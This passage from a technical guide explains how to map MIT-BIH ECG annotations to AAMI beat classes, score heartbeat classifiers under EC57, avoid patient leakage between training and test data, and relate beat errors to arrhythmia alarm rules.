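| Q: paced or unclassifiable | / paced; f fusion of paced and normal; Q unclassifiable; ? not classified during learning | 15 |

The letters are easy to misread because N, S, V, F and Q each name both a symbol and a class. Case also matters. If a program converts all symbols to capitals, a dangerous "r" beat becomes "R" and moves from class V to class N, while an atrial escape beat ("e") becomes a ventricular one ("E").

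Other symbols mark non-beat events, such as changes in rhythm or signal quality, and belong to none of the five classes. PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database Directory* warns that its beat totals include two kinds of non-beat events: atrial impulses that never reached the lower chambers, and ventricular flutter waves. A developer whose totals differ slightly from the published ones should check the counts of these events first.

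A developer can also choose the wrong mapping from the right software. *ECG annotation code mapping macros* (Moody, 1983), a file in the same package, provides a general-purpose mapping called map2, which sends supraventricular escape beats, paced beats and unclassifiable beats to normal, and flutter waves to ventricular. A developer who used map2 for an EC57 test would credit the classifier for calling a paced beat normal. Research papers often put supraventricular escape beats in N as well, so two S scores may not cover the same beats.

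Moody's reference program counts all S beats as N unless the user asks for supraventricular statistics. Both settings are legitimate, but their N columns are not comparable. The program's manual, PhysioNet's *bxb*, describes the program as required for conformity, whereas the 1998 edition of the standard recommends it "or equivalent". A developer may therefore write a replacement, which a reviewer can check by running both programs on the same files.

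### A strip mapped beat by beat

Suppose the reference file for a patient with left bundle branch block contains the following marks.

| Mark | Meaning | Class |
|---|---|---|
| L | left bundle branch block beat | N |
| L | left bundle branch block beat | N |
| A | atrial premature beat | S |
| L | left bundle branch block beat | N |
| + (VT | rhythm changes to VT | none |
| V | ventricular premature beat | V |
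| V | ventricular premature beat | V |
| V | ventricular premature beat | V |
| + (N | rhythm returns to normal | none |
| F | fusion beat | F |
| x | atrial impulse that did not get through | none |
| j | junctional escape beat | S |
| L | left bundle branch block beat | N |

The thirteen marks become ten classified beats: N N S N V V V F S N. This string doesn't show that the patient has a conduction fault. Two beats are labelled S, although one came early and the other was an escape beat that ended a pause. The V class likewise includes both premature ventricular beats, which interrupt the normal sequence, and ventricular escape beats, which may be all that keeps the heart beating when the normal impulse fails. Treatment that suppresses premature beats could be dangerous for a patient who depends on escape beats.

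The mapping keeps the time of each beat, so software can recover some of the lost information by measuring whether a beat came early or late, but it cannot recover the bundle branch block from the class and time alone.

### Patients hidden by a good score

Bundle branch block was a major source of false alarms at UCSF. EC57 puts beats with this fault in class N with ordinary beats, so a large number of easy beats can hide poor results on the harder ones. In a hypothetical test set of 85,000 ordinary beats and 5,000 bundle branch block beats, a classifier that wrongly labels 0.1% of the ordinary beats and 10% of the others as ventricular has an error of only 0.65% over the whole N class. A patient with bundle branch block and a heart rate of 80 would still get eight false ventricular labels a minute on average. Buyers should ask for separate error rates for left (L) and right (R) bundle branch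 block beats, which are easy to calculate from the original symbols.

Four of the 48 MIT-BIH recordings come from patients with pacemakers, as do two of the 80 in the American Heart Association (AHA) database, the other main test set. These old recordings did not preserve the signal well enough to test monitors that use special circuits to detect the pacemaker's electrical pulse, so AAMI tells developers of those monitors to leave out all six. Developers of devices meant to analyse paced recordings made without such circuits must report results for each of the six individually, but still exclude them from the totals.

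As a result, an EC57 total provides no evidence about patients with pacemakers. The Q class makes this harder to notice because it appears to include paced beats, but the test removes almost all of them. It also combines paced beats, which a monitor should recognise, with beats that the experts could not identify. A hospital that monitors many patients with pacemakers needs a separate test on recent recordings that preserve the pacing pulse. It also needs to know whether the result depends on the setting for paced beats, which UCSF nurses often left off.

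### Why researchers merge or drop F and Q

Excluding the paced recordings leaves about 15 Q beats among 100,000. A classifier that labels ten of them correctly has a sensitivity of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 42% to 85%. One more correct beat would raise the sensitivity by almost seven percentage points. Averaging the sensitivities of all five classes gives each Q beat as much weight as 6,000 N beats.

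The F (fusion) class has about 800 beats, but roughly nine in ten of them come from two recordings, numbers 208 and 213. A classifier's score on this class therefore mostly measures how well it labels two people's fusion beats, and the score could be very different for a third person. Fusion beats are also hard to define. They occur when a normal impulse and a ventricular one activate the lower chambers at about the same time, so their shape can fall anywhere between those of normal and ventricular beats.

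For these reasons many researchers leave Q out and either drop F or merge it with V, and they don't always say which. PhysioNet's *ECG heartbeat classification*, a manual page for the free toolbox ECG-Kit, lists N, S, V and F as its classes, but its printed results for recording 208 have no F row or column. The database labels 992 beats in that recording V and 373 F. The results list 1,365 ventricular beats, which is the sum of the two, so the toolbox evidently merged them. It classified 255 of the 1,365 as normal, for a sensitivity of 81%. The merged table doesn't show whether those 255 were mostly borderline fusion beats or plain ventricular beats, and missing plain ventricular beats would be a more serious failure.

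Merging F with V is reasonable for a monitor meant to catch ventricular activity, because a fusion beat begins partly in the lower chambers. Merging F with N would hide missed ventricular activity. Dropping F beats from the test is harder to defend for a live monitor, which will still have to label them. If the alarm logic accepts only V beats, a fusion beat in the middle of a run of VT could break the run and delay the alarm. A developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by publishing the full five-class table of counts alongside the merged result.

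### Beat classes, rhythms and diagnoses

A classifier can label every beat correctly and still miss the patient's arrhythmia. In atrial fibrillation, most impulses reach the lower chambers by the normal route, so the correct label is usually N. The irregular timing and missing atrial wave indicate the arrhythmia. Asystole has no beats to label, and ventricular fibrillation has no well-defined QRS complexes. EC57 excludes ventricular fibrillation segments from the beat-by-beat comparison and tests their detection separately.

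The MIT-BIH database labels rhythms separately from beats. PhysioNet lists 15 common rhythm labels, including "(AFIB" for atrial fibrillation and "(VT" for ventricular tachycardia. Some rhythm labels also reuse letters from the beat labels with different meanings. For example, "(B" is ventricular bigeminy, in which every second beat is ventricular, whereas "B" alone is a bundle branch block beat. EC57 testing uses only the rhythm labels for fibrillation and flutter, and covers VT indirectly through runs of V beats. Moody's *Evaluating ECG Analyzers* defines a short run as three to five beats and a long run as six or more.

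A diagnosis is broader still, and may depend on the shape of the whole trace or on facts outside it. In the PhysioNet challenges of 2020 and 2021, which were public competitions in classifying ECGs, each recording came with a list of codes from SNOMED CT, an international terminology for clinical findings. The list applied to the whole trace and could include rhythms, conduction faults and single ectopic beats. It can show that a recording contains a premature ventricular beat, but not which beat it was, so it can't replace beat labels in an EC57 test.

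Devices also need a shared vocabulary to exchange results. IEEE (2012) extends the ISO/IEEE 11073 family of medical device standards with terms for ECG beats, parts of the waveform, rhythms and noise. ISO (2014) adopted the same terms for exchange between devices, clinical systems and remote monitoring services. A shared code lets the receiver read the message, but the sender may have defined the event differently.

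### Errors in translation

VT is the clearest example of a code with several definitions. One monitor may report it after three ventricular beats and another after six, with different minimum rates. If both send the same code, a central station can show VT for a four-beat run from the first monitor but nothing for an identical run from the second. A hospital comparing VT counts between wards could mistake this difference in definitions for a difference between patients.

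Translation can also lose detail permanently. The AHA database has no separate code for supraventricular beats, so Moody's conversion from MIT-BIH symbols to AHA codes turns them all into N, and converting the file back does not restore them. The code "R" also differs between the two sets. In AHA files it means a ventricular beat on the previous T wave, but in MIT-BIH files it means a right bundle branch block beat. Anyone who reads an AHA file with the MIT-BIH table will therefore classify those ventricular beats as N. Translating a broad class into a narrow term adds unsupported detail. If a gateway turns every S beat into "premature atrial contraction", it will report junctional escape beats as early atrial ones.

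Labels missing from the table can disappear without warning. *ECG annotation codes* (Baker and Moody, 1981) reserves several codes for users to define. The comparison program does not treat these codes as beats, so it skips them. If a developer assigns one of these codes to a new kind of beat, the test will count each such beat as missed even though the device detected it. In live use, a gateway with a catch-all rule might map an unfamiliar label to "normal" or "other", which is more dangerous because nobody sees an error.

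Messages about signal quality need the same care. When a device suspends its analysis, the test file should mark the start and end, so that the program can count the beats missed in that time separately. Without those marks, the missed beats look like ordinary detection errors. Losing the message is worse on a ward, because the central station may show no alarms for a patient whose monitor has stopped analysing the rhythm.

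Moody argues that the method of producing the test labels becomes part of the system under test, and that the manufacturer must disclose it. By the same reasoning, if a hospital's gateway maps beat labels differently from the supplier's evaluation, the published scores are for a different system than the one the hospital uses.

### Checklist for reviewing a mapping table

- Ask for the whole table, the edition of EC57 behind it and the software version it belongs to. It should list every label the system can produce.
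- Compare each row with the standard. Escape beats, paced beats, unclassifiable beats and flutter waves are the likeliest to be in the wrong place.
- Check that the program preserves upper and lower case and knows which database's codes it is reading.
- Count the beats under each symbol before mapping and in each class afterwards. The developer should be able to explain every beat that disappears.
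- Feed in a label that is not in the table. The program should stop or report an error, and should never choose "normal".
- Find out whether the developer merged or dropped F or Q, and ask for the counts before that step.
- Ask for separate results for patients with bundle branch block and patients with pacemakers.
- For each rhythm code, write down the sender's minimum number of beats, rate and duration, and compare them with what the receiving system assumes.
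- Send a known example of every message, including "analysis suspended", through the hospital's own gateway and read what appears at the far end. Repeat this after any software update.

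## Testing a beat classifier

Once the mapping is settled, the developer can run the classifier on labelled recordings and count its errors. The score depends heavily on which patients the developer used for training. The same design can score ten percentage points lower when it is tested only on patients who were not in the training data.

### Preparing the test

The developer first freezes the algorithm by fixing and recording the software version, the network's weights, every threshold and the mapping table. Anyone who looks at the results, adjusts a threshold and reruns the test has begun to train on the test data. Moody warns that developers can unintentionally tune an algorithm to its development recordings, which makes its score on them a poor guide to its performance on real patients. A developer who finds a genuine bug during the test should fix it, disclose the change and confirm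 the result on other recordings.

AAMI requires results on the MIT-BIH and Noise Stress Test databases for both ventricular and supraventricular beats, and also on the AHA database for ventricular beats. Developers who use one record from a database must report results on all its other records except the paced ones, so they cannot pick the recordings that suit them. The program receives each record from start to finish without rewinding, and the operator may not switch leads partway through or correct the output. AAMI imposes this "hands-off" rule because, with enough patience, an operator could correct almost any device's output to perfection.

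The first five minutes of each record are a learning period, in which the program can adapt to the patient's rhythm and its labels are not scored. A half-hour MIT-BIH record therefore provides 25 minutes of test data. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a patient can go into VT two minutes after a nurse attaches the electrodes. A hospital should ask how the monitor performs in the first five minutes, because an EC57 score excludes them.

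Developers can feed the stored samples straight into the software or convert them back into voltages and apply those to the monitor's inputs. Feeding in the samples directly gives exactly the same result every time. Using voltages also tests the amplifier and filters, although Moody notes that it is often hard to keep the playback device's clock in step with the monitor's. A developer who tests on a desktop computer must also show that the result holds on the actual device, which may have a slower processor or less precise arithmetic. Central stations need another check because one processor handles several patients. AAMI suggests sending the same waveform to every patient input at once, and requires results for all the inputs, not only the best.

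### Pairing the beats

The comparison program goes through the reference labels and the algorithm's labels in time order and pairs those that belong to the same heartbeat. Two labels can be paired only if they are within 150 milliseconds of each other. When several candidates are close together, the program uses the nearest. In this invented example, capital letters are the experts' reference labels and small letters are the algorithm's.

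| Experts | Algorithm | Difference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| N at 60.00 s | n at 60.04 s | 40 ms | pair, correct |
| V at 60.55 s | v at 60.68 s | 130 ms | pair, correct |
| no beat | n at 60.95 s | | extra beat |
| N at 61.60 s | n at 61.62 s | 20 ms | pair, correct |

The extra beat is probably a T wave, the broader hump that follows each QRS complex as the lower chambers recover. If the algorithm had marked the ventricular beat at 60.72 seconds, 170 milliseconds late, the program would have counted two errors, a missed ventricular beat and an extra beat.

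Widening the window would remove such errors and raise the score. Moody's program allows a wider window or a different start time, but prints the warning "non-standard comparison selected" if either is used. A reviewer should therefore ask for the exact command and the full output.

Ventricular fibrillation is exempt from beat-by-beat scoring because it has no distinct beats to pair, but the exemption applies only when the fibrillation is real. If the algorithm reports fibrillation during a normal rhythm, every beat in that stretch counts as missed.

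### Sensitivity and PPV from the confusion matrix

The program adds each pair to a table called a confusion matrix, with the experts' labels in the rows and the algorithm's in the columns. Here is an invented example for a single patient with a heart rate of about 78 beats per minute.

| Experts' label | n | s | v | Missed | Missed while suspended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1,780 | 10 | 12 | 3 | 5 | 1,810 |
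| S | 14 | 24 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| V | 6 | 1 | 90 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| F | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| No beat | 5 | 0 | 6 | | | 11 |

The algorithm found 90 of the 100 ventricular beats, so its ventricular sensitivity is 90%. It also labelled 20 other things as ventricular beats: 12 normal beats, two supraventricular beats and six instances of noise or T waves. Its ventricular PPV is 90 ÷ (90 + 20), or 82%. For supraventricular beats, the sensitivity is 24 ÷ 40, or 60%, and the PPV is 24 ÷ (24 + 11), or 69%.

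The PPV calculation leaves out the six fusion beats that the algorithm labelled as ventricular. AAMI designed the formula this way so that labelling fusion beats as ventricular neither raises nor lowers an algorithm's score. However, a ventricular beat that the algorithm labels as fusion counts as a miss.

Beats that the algorithm misses while its analysis is suspended still lower its sensitivity, so suspending analysis whenever the signal is noisy can't improve that figure. It can improve the PPV, so a reviewer should read the PPV alongside the total time that analysis was suspended.

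Overall accuracy hides most of this. The algorithm labelled 1,894 of the patient's 1,960 beats correctly (96.6%) but missed two-fifths of the supraventricular beats. A program that labelled every beat normal would have been 92.3% accurate.

The results for each record are the most useful part of an EC57 report. Moody's program can also write a file that marks each error on the recording, so a developer can look at the waveform behind it. The spacing of errors matters because twenty missed beats in a row could set off a false asystole alarm, while twenty scattered over 25 minutes may have little effect.

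### Scoring runs and episodes

Alarm logic for ventricular tachycardia (VT) usually needs several ventricular beats in a row, so a classifier can find nearly every ventricular beat and still miss the arrhythmia. Suppose it recognises 95% of ventricular beats and its errors are independent. The chance that it labels every beat of a six-beat run correctly is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Real errors cluster in particular patients, so detection would be better than this for most patients and much worse for a few.

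EC57 therefore scores runs separately. To measure sensitivity, the program takes each run in the experts' labels and finds the algorithm's longest unbroken series of ventricular or fusion labels between 150 milliseconds before the run's first beat and 150 milliseconds after its last. To measure positive predictive value (PPV), it starts from the algorithm's runs and looks for matching beats in the experts' labels.

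Take an eight-beat run of VT in which the algorithm calls the fourth beat normal:

- experts: V V V V V V V V
- algorithm: v v v n v v v v

The algorithm detects seven of the eight beats, a sensitivity of 88%. But the longest unbroken series it detects is only four beats, so it has reported a long run as a short one, and an alarm that needs six beats would not sound. PhysioNet's *rxr*, the manual for the reference program that scores runs, describes a listing in which this error would appear as "6/4", where 6 means any run of more than five beats.

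The problem does not appear in the PPV for runs. The algorithm reported one run of three beats and one of four, and both count as correct short runs because all seven beats were truly ventricular. A supplier who quotes only this PPV could leave out the failure that matters to the patient.

Run scores can also overstate performance. The scoring program counts any mixture of ventricular and fusion labels as a run, so v v f v v v would receive full credit even if the fusion label prevented the monitor's alarm from sounding. The developer should check that the alarm logic and the scoring program define a run the same way.

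Atrial and ventricular fibrillation have a start and an end rather than a number of beats, so EC57 scores them as episodes. An episode marked by the experts counts as detected if the algorithm's episode overlaps it at all. If an algorithm recognises only 30 seconds of a ten-minute episode, its episode sensitivity is 100% and its duration sensitivity is 5%. For ventricular fibrillation, the time from onset to alarm is more important than either figure, and AAMI requires makers of real-time monitors to report it for each record.

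### Pooled and averaged results

A developer can combine the records by pooling all the beats or by averaging the results for each patient, and the two methods can give very different results. If a classifier finds 990 of 1,000 ventricular beats in one patient and 2 of 10 in another, its sensitivity is 98.2% when the beats are pooled and 59.5% when the two patients' results are averaged.

| | Calculation | Sensitivity |
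|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 990 ÷ 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Patient B | 2 ÷ 10 | 20.0% |
| Pooled | 992 ÷ 1,010 | 98.2% |
| Averaged by record | (99.0 + 20.0) ÷ 2 | 59.5% |

The pooled figure, which AAMI calls the gross statistic, is the share of all the ventricular beats in the collection that the classifier found. It is useful to someone who wants a total count of ectopic beats from a large archive. The average shows how well the classifier did for a typical patient. That is closer to what a hospital wants to know, because each patient needs protection regardless of how many ectopic beats the others have.

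Even so, AAMI bases most of its required totals on pooled figures. When some patients have only a few events, a single beat can change the average a lot. If the classifier had found one more beat in patient B, the average would have risen by five percentage points and the pooled figure by 0.1. The problem is worse for PPV. If a patient has one ventricular beat and the classifier finds it along with one false one, that patient's PPV is 50%, which can lower the average as much as a patient with hundreds of errors. AAMI left the average ventricular PPV out of its requirements for this reason.

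The spread of results between patients is more informative than either total. AAMI considers it a somewhat better basis for predicting real performance, provided that the recordings resemble the hospital's patients. A buyer can ask how many patients had a sensitivity below, say, 90%, and then look at those patients' beats. Patients without ventricular beats, as in ten of the AHA records, have no sensitivity to report, but they still need a line in the table because they can have false detections.

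AAMI mentions the bootstrap as a way to put a margin of error on a pooled figure. The developer draws patients at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample has as many patients as the test set. The developer then calculates the pooled sensitivity and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results give the interval. Drawing whole patients rather than individual beats is essential, because beats from the same heart are not independent. With only patients A and B, a quarter of the samples would contain A twice and give 99%, half would contain both and give 98.2%, and a quarter would contain B twice and give 20%. The interval would run from 20% to 99% because two patients provide so little evidence.

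### Leakage between training and test

EC57 specifies how to score a test but not how to divide recordings between training and testing. Many researchers have pooled all the beats from a database and randomly set some aside for testing. Beats from one person look very similar, so nearly every test beat then has close copies in the training set, a problem called leakage. The classifier can score well by recognising the patient, which doesn't help it classify beats from new patients.

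In 2004, de Chazal and colleagues introduced a split by patient, which has since become the usual benchmark. They divided the 44 unpaced MIT-BIH records into 22 for training and 22 for testing, first separating odd and even record numbers, then exchanging some records to balance the classes. *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) lists the records and beat counts for each half.

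| | N | S | V | F | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 45,866 | 944 | 3,788 | 415 | 8 |
| Test | 44,259 | 1,837 | 3,221 | 388 | 7 |

The split has flaws. Records 201 and 202 come from the same person but are on opposite sides, so a little leakage remains. Two records contain most of the fusion beats, with 208 in the training half and 213 in the test half, so the fusion beats in each half come mainly from one patient. Researchers have also used the same 22 test records for two decades. Each new team can see which designs did well on them, so the field has had many chances to tune its methods to these patients.

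Silva and colleagues examined 122 papers from 2017 to 2024. Only 37 (30%) split their data by patient, while 68 (56%) followed the AAMI recommendations and 96 (79%) used the MIT-BIH database. The reviewers chose 100 of the papers mainly for their citations and the other 22 for their focus on small, low-power devices, so these percentages describe influential and device-oriented work rather than the whole field. The low share of patient-based splits is still a concern because later researchers tend to copy the papers they cite. Within the sample, papers that mixed patients across training and test data had generally been more influential than those that kept them separate.

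The difference can be large in studies that tried both designs. Two clear examples in the review are a convolutional neural network, which scans the signal for learned patterns, and a low-power network by Xing and colleagues.

| Classifier | Measure | Beats shuffled | Patients kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Accuracy | 99.5% | 88.3% |
| | Sensitivity | 97.0% | 90.9% |
| | PPV | 98.8% | 48.3% |
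| Xing and colleagues | Accuracy | 98.3% | 92.1% |

The convolutional network's PPV fell by half, a much greater loss than the accuracy suggests. Leakage may not explain all of it. Shuffling also lets a classifier learn from all 44 records, while de Chazal's split leaves it only 22, and a classifier trained on less varied data may do worse on new people. Either way, a buyer can't rely on the score from shuffled beats to predict performance on new patients.

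Accuracy is a poor measure even with a clean split. In de Chazal's test half, 89.0% of the beats are normal, so a program that called every beat normal would miss every ventricular beat and still score slightly higher than the convolutional network's 88.3%.

Results for each class are more useful. Silva and colleagues found only five papers that followed AAMI, split by patient and considered low-power hardware. Besides Xing's, these were by Farag, by Raj and Ray, by Yan and colleagues, and by Mao and colleagues, who gave no figures by class. The other four reported these results on new patients:

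| Classifier | V sensitivity | V PPV | S sensitivity | S PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farag | 95% | 96% | 82% | 83% |
| Raj and Ray | 82% | 62% | 72% | 52% |
| Yan and colleagues | 77% | 59% | 67% | 46% |
| Xing and colleagues | 69% | 76% | not given | not given |

Farag's results show that a classifier can do well on unfamiliar patients, at least on these 22 records. The three classifiers with figures for both classes all did worse on supraventricular beats, which is plausible because these beats often have a normal shape and differ mainly in their timing. Only Raj and Ray reported results for fusion beats, with a sensitivity of 18% and a PPV of 2%. Their overall accuracy was 86.9% with 22 records for training and 22 for testing, but 96.1% with 20 for training and 24 for testing, so the choice of patients can change a result by as much as leakage does.

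Readers should check which test produced a quoted score. The review's summary tables list the studies by Xing and colleagues and by Raj and Ray as splitting data by patient, but the accuracies printed beside those entries (98.26% and 96.29%) come from shuffled data.

Leakage can also occur after a correct split if the developer uses the test patients to choose between models or decide when to stop training. Using a third group of patients for those decisions keeps the test group untouched until the end. If the developer copies rare beats to balance the classes before splitting the data, identical beats can end up in both the training and test sets. Balancing the test set as well makes rare beats look common and inflates the PPV.

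Some classifiers learn from the patient on purpose. Mao and colleagues' chip scored 93.7% before it adapted to each patient and 97.4% afterwards. In *Signal Processing for Automatic Heartbeat Classification and Patient Adaptation in the Electrocardiogram*, Llamedo Soria (2012) found that having an expert label just 12 beats per recording raised average accuracy by 13% and PPV by 36%. A test of such a product should allow for these gains, but they apply only where somebody will label the beats. A hospital with no one to do this at the bedside should ask for the score without adaptation.

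### What the standard recordings leave out

Even a correctly run EC57 test covers a narrow group of patients. AAMI warned in 1998 that the databases did not represent paced patients, arrhythmias that start above the heart's lower chambers, or the interference common in clinical use. It called the resulting scores "uncertain indicators" of clinical performance. AAMI counted seven MIT-BIH records with a fast rhythm that starts above the lower chambers and only three with a junctional rhythm, which is too few to measure reliably how well a classifier handles that rhythm.

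The MIT-BIH recordings also have only two leads and were made on portable tape recorders of the 1970s, which captured a narrower range of frequencies than a modern diagnostic ECG. None of them comes from a single-lead patch or a watch, where the electrodes are closer together and the beats have different shapes. A good MIT-BIH score is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work well on a wearable, even if the wearable runs the same software.

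The MIT-BIH database includes no children. According to Silva and colleagues, the youngest person in it was 23. Children's hearts beat faster and their QRS complexes are narrower, so timing rules and shapes that a program learned from adults may not fit them. A paediatric unit needs results from tests of the program on children of the ages it treats.

The rarest rhythms most need a reliable test. Developers who claim to detect ventricular fibrillation must use a database from Creighton University, with 35 single-lead recordings of eight minutes each, in addition to the AHA and MIT-BIH databases. Even if a program detected the arrhythmia in all 35 recordings, and each came from a different patient, its true miss rate could still be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence. To show a miss rate below 1%, it would need to detect about 300 episodes from different patients without a miss. The Creighton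 recordings also contain too few of the signals that provoke false detections, according to AAMI, so developers need the other databases to measure false detections.

### Testing on outside data

The best way to close most of these gaps is external validation, in which the developer runs the frozen classifier on recordings from another hospital, with other equipment and other annotators. Llamedo Soria's thesis is an early example. He trained his classifier on one group of MIT-BIH patients and tested it on a second group, where it found 81% of ventricular beats with a PPV of 87%, and 77% of supraventricular beats with a PPV of 39%. He then ran it on a separate database from St Petersburg, with comparable results.

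One reason may be his choice of features. He looked for measurements that would carry over to new patients and settled on eight, all time intervals. The height of a beat changes with electrode position, whereas its width and the time since the previous beat change much less. He also concluded that many short recordings from different people are worth more than long recordings from a few, because people differ so much. A developer with a fixed annotation budget should therefore spend it on more patients rather than longer recordings.

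A classifier's performance can drop on recordings from a new source. Silva and colleagues describe a network by Ran and colleagues that sorts 12-lead recordings into 26 rhythm types. The dataset had more than 200,000 recordings. The network got every label right in 86.7% of recordings from its own source and 80% of those from outside. This test covered rhythms rather than beats, but it shows that a very large dataset does not remove the need for outside data. The more recent DeepRhythmAI study (2025) tested rhythm detection on clinical recordings instead of the standard databases.

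A classifier may score lower on recordings from another hospital partly because annotators there label borderline beats differently. The developer should examine a sample of the errors before attributing the drop to the classifier. The developer should also use the outside recordings only once. If the developer retrains on them after a bad result, they become development data, and the developer needs a new set to support the next claim.

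### Adding noise on purpose

It is hard to tell from an ordinary recording whether a classifier failed because of noise or because the beats were difficult to classify. The noise stress test separates the two by adding known amounts of noise to a clean recording and running the classifier on both versions. Any extra errors on the noisy version must come from the noise. A developer can repeat the test at different noise levels to find the level at which performance drops sharply.

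Researchers recorded real noise by placing ordinary ECG electrodes on the limbs of active volunteers, in positions where the heart's signal did not show. The three recordings represent a drifting baseline, electrode movement and muscle activity. Moody's software adds no noise for the first five minutes of a record, then alternates two minutes of noise with two minutes of clean signal.

A reader who sees only the total sensitivity can miss poor performance in noise. In a half-hour record, 13 of the 25 test minutes are noisy and 12 are clean. A classifier that finds 98% of ventricular beats in the clean stretches and 60% in the noisy ones would have an overall sensitivity of about 78%, if the beats were evenly spread. Developers should report results for the noisy minutes separately, along with how much of that time the classifier was suspended.

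Critics of the test object that some noise does more than add to the signal, and that recorded noise may not match what happens on a ward. Moody accepts both points but argues that most troublesome noise is additive and that the recordings closely resemble the noise in ordinary portable ECGs. His argument is convincing for the portable recorders of that period, but weaker for a wrist device or a dry electrode, which may produce other kinds of interference. The maker of such a device can record noise from its own sensors and add it with the same software.

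### Subgroups and annotators

A developer who collects new recordings should decide beforehand which groups of patients to report separately. Besides bundle branch block and pacemakers, the list could include age, sex, electrode arrangement and recorder model. The developer should report the number of patients in each group as well as the number of beats, because 20,000 beats from six people with pacemakers only show how the classifier performs on those six people.

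New recordings also need trustworthy labels. For the MIT-BIH database, two cardiologists independently corrected an existing set of labels for every record, then settled their differences. Starting from existing labels saves a great deal of work, but it becomes a problem if those labels come from the classifier under test, because a tired annotator may leave a doubtful label unchanged, which then counts in the classifier's favour. The first labels should come from a different program, or the annotators should start with unlabelled traces.

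The developer should keep both experts' original labels and publish how often they agreed before the discussion. Moody's beat-comparison program can calculate this if one expert's file is used in place of the algorithm's. If two cardiologists agree on only 90% of supraventricular beats in a set of recordings, a classifier that scores 92% against their final labels may have reached the highest accuracy these recordings can measure, and a rival classifier's score of 94% is no reason to prefer the rival.

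## Setting thresholds, delays and alarm priorities

A monitor sounds an alarm when the classifier's beat labels meet a fixed rule, such as a minimum number of ventricular beats in a row. These rules limit what even a perfect classifier can achieve. If the rule for ventricular tachycardia (VT) is five ventricular beats at more than 100 a minute, the VT alarm will not sound for a four-beat run at 200 or an hour of VT at 95. Someone must also decide how long the monitor waits before sounding an alarm, how urgent the alarm sounds, and which limits each patient gets.

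### Five rules for life-threatening rhythms

*Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) defined five alarms for PhysioNet's public competition that year. The last column of the table, calculated from those definitions, gives the shortest time in which a rhythm exactly at the limit could satisfy each rule.

| Alarm | Definition | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
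| Asystole | No QRS complex for at least 4 seconds | 4 s |
| Extreme bradycardia (slow rhythm) | Heart rate below 40 a minute for 5 consecutive beats | 6 s |
| Extreme tachycardia (fast rhythm) | Heart rate above 140 a minute for 17 consecutive beats | 6.9 s |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 5 or more ventricular beats at more than 100 a minute | 2.4 s |
| Ventricular flutter or fibrillation | Fibrillatory, flutter or oscillatory waveform for at least 4 seconds | 4 s |

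The competition also used a time limit from ANSI/AAMI EC13:2002, an American standard for cardiac monitors, under which the event must begin no more than ten seconds before the alarm.

The bradycardia rule can break that limit. At 20 beats a minute, the beats are three seconds apart, so five of them take 12 seconds. The asystole rule does not trigger, because no gap reaches four seconds. A rule that waits for a set number of beats takes longer to trigger as the bradycardia worsens. Wording the rule as "fewer than five beats in six seconds" would let the alarm trigger after six seconds at any slow rate. A developer should check every rule this way, at rates well beyond the alarm threshold as well as just past it.

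According to *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*, the competition's annotators also used these definitions to judge whether each alarm was true. But Clifford and colleagues point out that staff sometimes adjust the limits for fast and slow rhythms at the bedside, and the competition removed those settings for consistency. If a nurse had set the lower limit to 50, an alarm at 45 would be true under her setting but false under the table. Anyone evaluating alarms should record the rule in force when each one sounded.

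In some of the newest machine-learned products, fixed rules still determine which events the programs review. Insertable cardiac monitors are small recorders that doctors place under the skin to detect arrhythmias over long periods. In *A Large, Real‐World Cohort Analysis of Arrhythmia Detection and Therapeutic Interventions*, the device records a pause after three seconds, a slow rhythm after four slow beats and VT after 16 fast intervals in a row. Machine-learned programs then review the fast rhythms and pauses and discard the false ones. They reportedly keep more than 99% of true detections, but this figure covers only events that the rules had already found. A 12-beat run of VT is too short to meet the rule, so the device would still miss it even if the programs improved.

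### From beat errors to alarm errors

The earlier calculation for a six-beat run also applies to a five-beat rule. If a classifier detects each ventricular beat with probability p and its errors are independent, it detects all the beats in a run of exactly five with probability p⁵. With p = 0.95, it detects 77% of these runs and misses nearly a quarter, although it misses only one beat in 20. With p = 0.99, it detects 95% of them.

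A longer run can trigger the alarm even if the classifier mislabels a beat, because any five consecutive correctly labelled beats are enough. For example, if the classifier mislabels the second beat of an eight-beat run, the third to seventh can still trigger the alarm.

| Length of run | p = 0.90 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 beats | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 8 beats | 77% | 89% | 98% |
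| 10 beats | 89% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 15 beats | 97% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

In a long run of VT, a misclassified beat delays the alarm only briefly, because the count starts again. At 180 beats a minute, if the classifier mislabels the fourth beat, the alarm comes at the ninth beat instead of the fifth, about 1.3 seconds later. On these assumptions, a five-beat rule almost never misses sustained VT, the most dangerous kind.

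A designer could also accept any four ventricular labels out of five. With p = 0.95, this would raise the share of five-beat runs caught from 77% to 98%, but it would also cause more false alarms. If the classifier wrongly labels 1% of normal beats as ventricular, the chance of five such errors in a row is one in ten billion, and the chance of at least four in five is about one in 20 million, or 500 times higher.

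Those tiny probabilities assume that errors are independent, which is far from true. The UCSF patients had roughly 200 million heartbeats during the month of the audit. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 1%, a five-beat rule would have produced about 0.02 false VT alarms, but the monitors produced more than 3,300.

Errors come in groups for several reasons. An electrode that moves for three seconds can corrupt every beat in that time. A patient with bundle branch block has wide complexes all day, so software that mistakes one for a ventricular beat is likely to mistake the next. Beats in a run of VT often start from the same place and look alike, so the classifier tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms Using Different Methods of Probability and Class Assignment* notes that the widely used Pan–Tompkins method cannot handle differently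 shaped QRS complexes, so it is unsuitable on its own for analysing VT.

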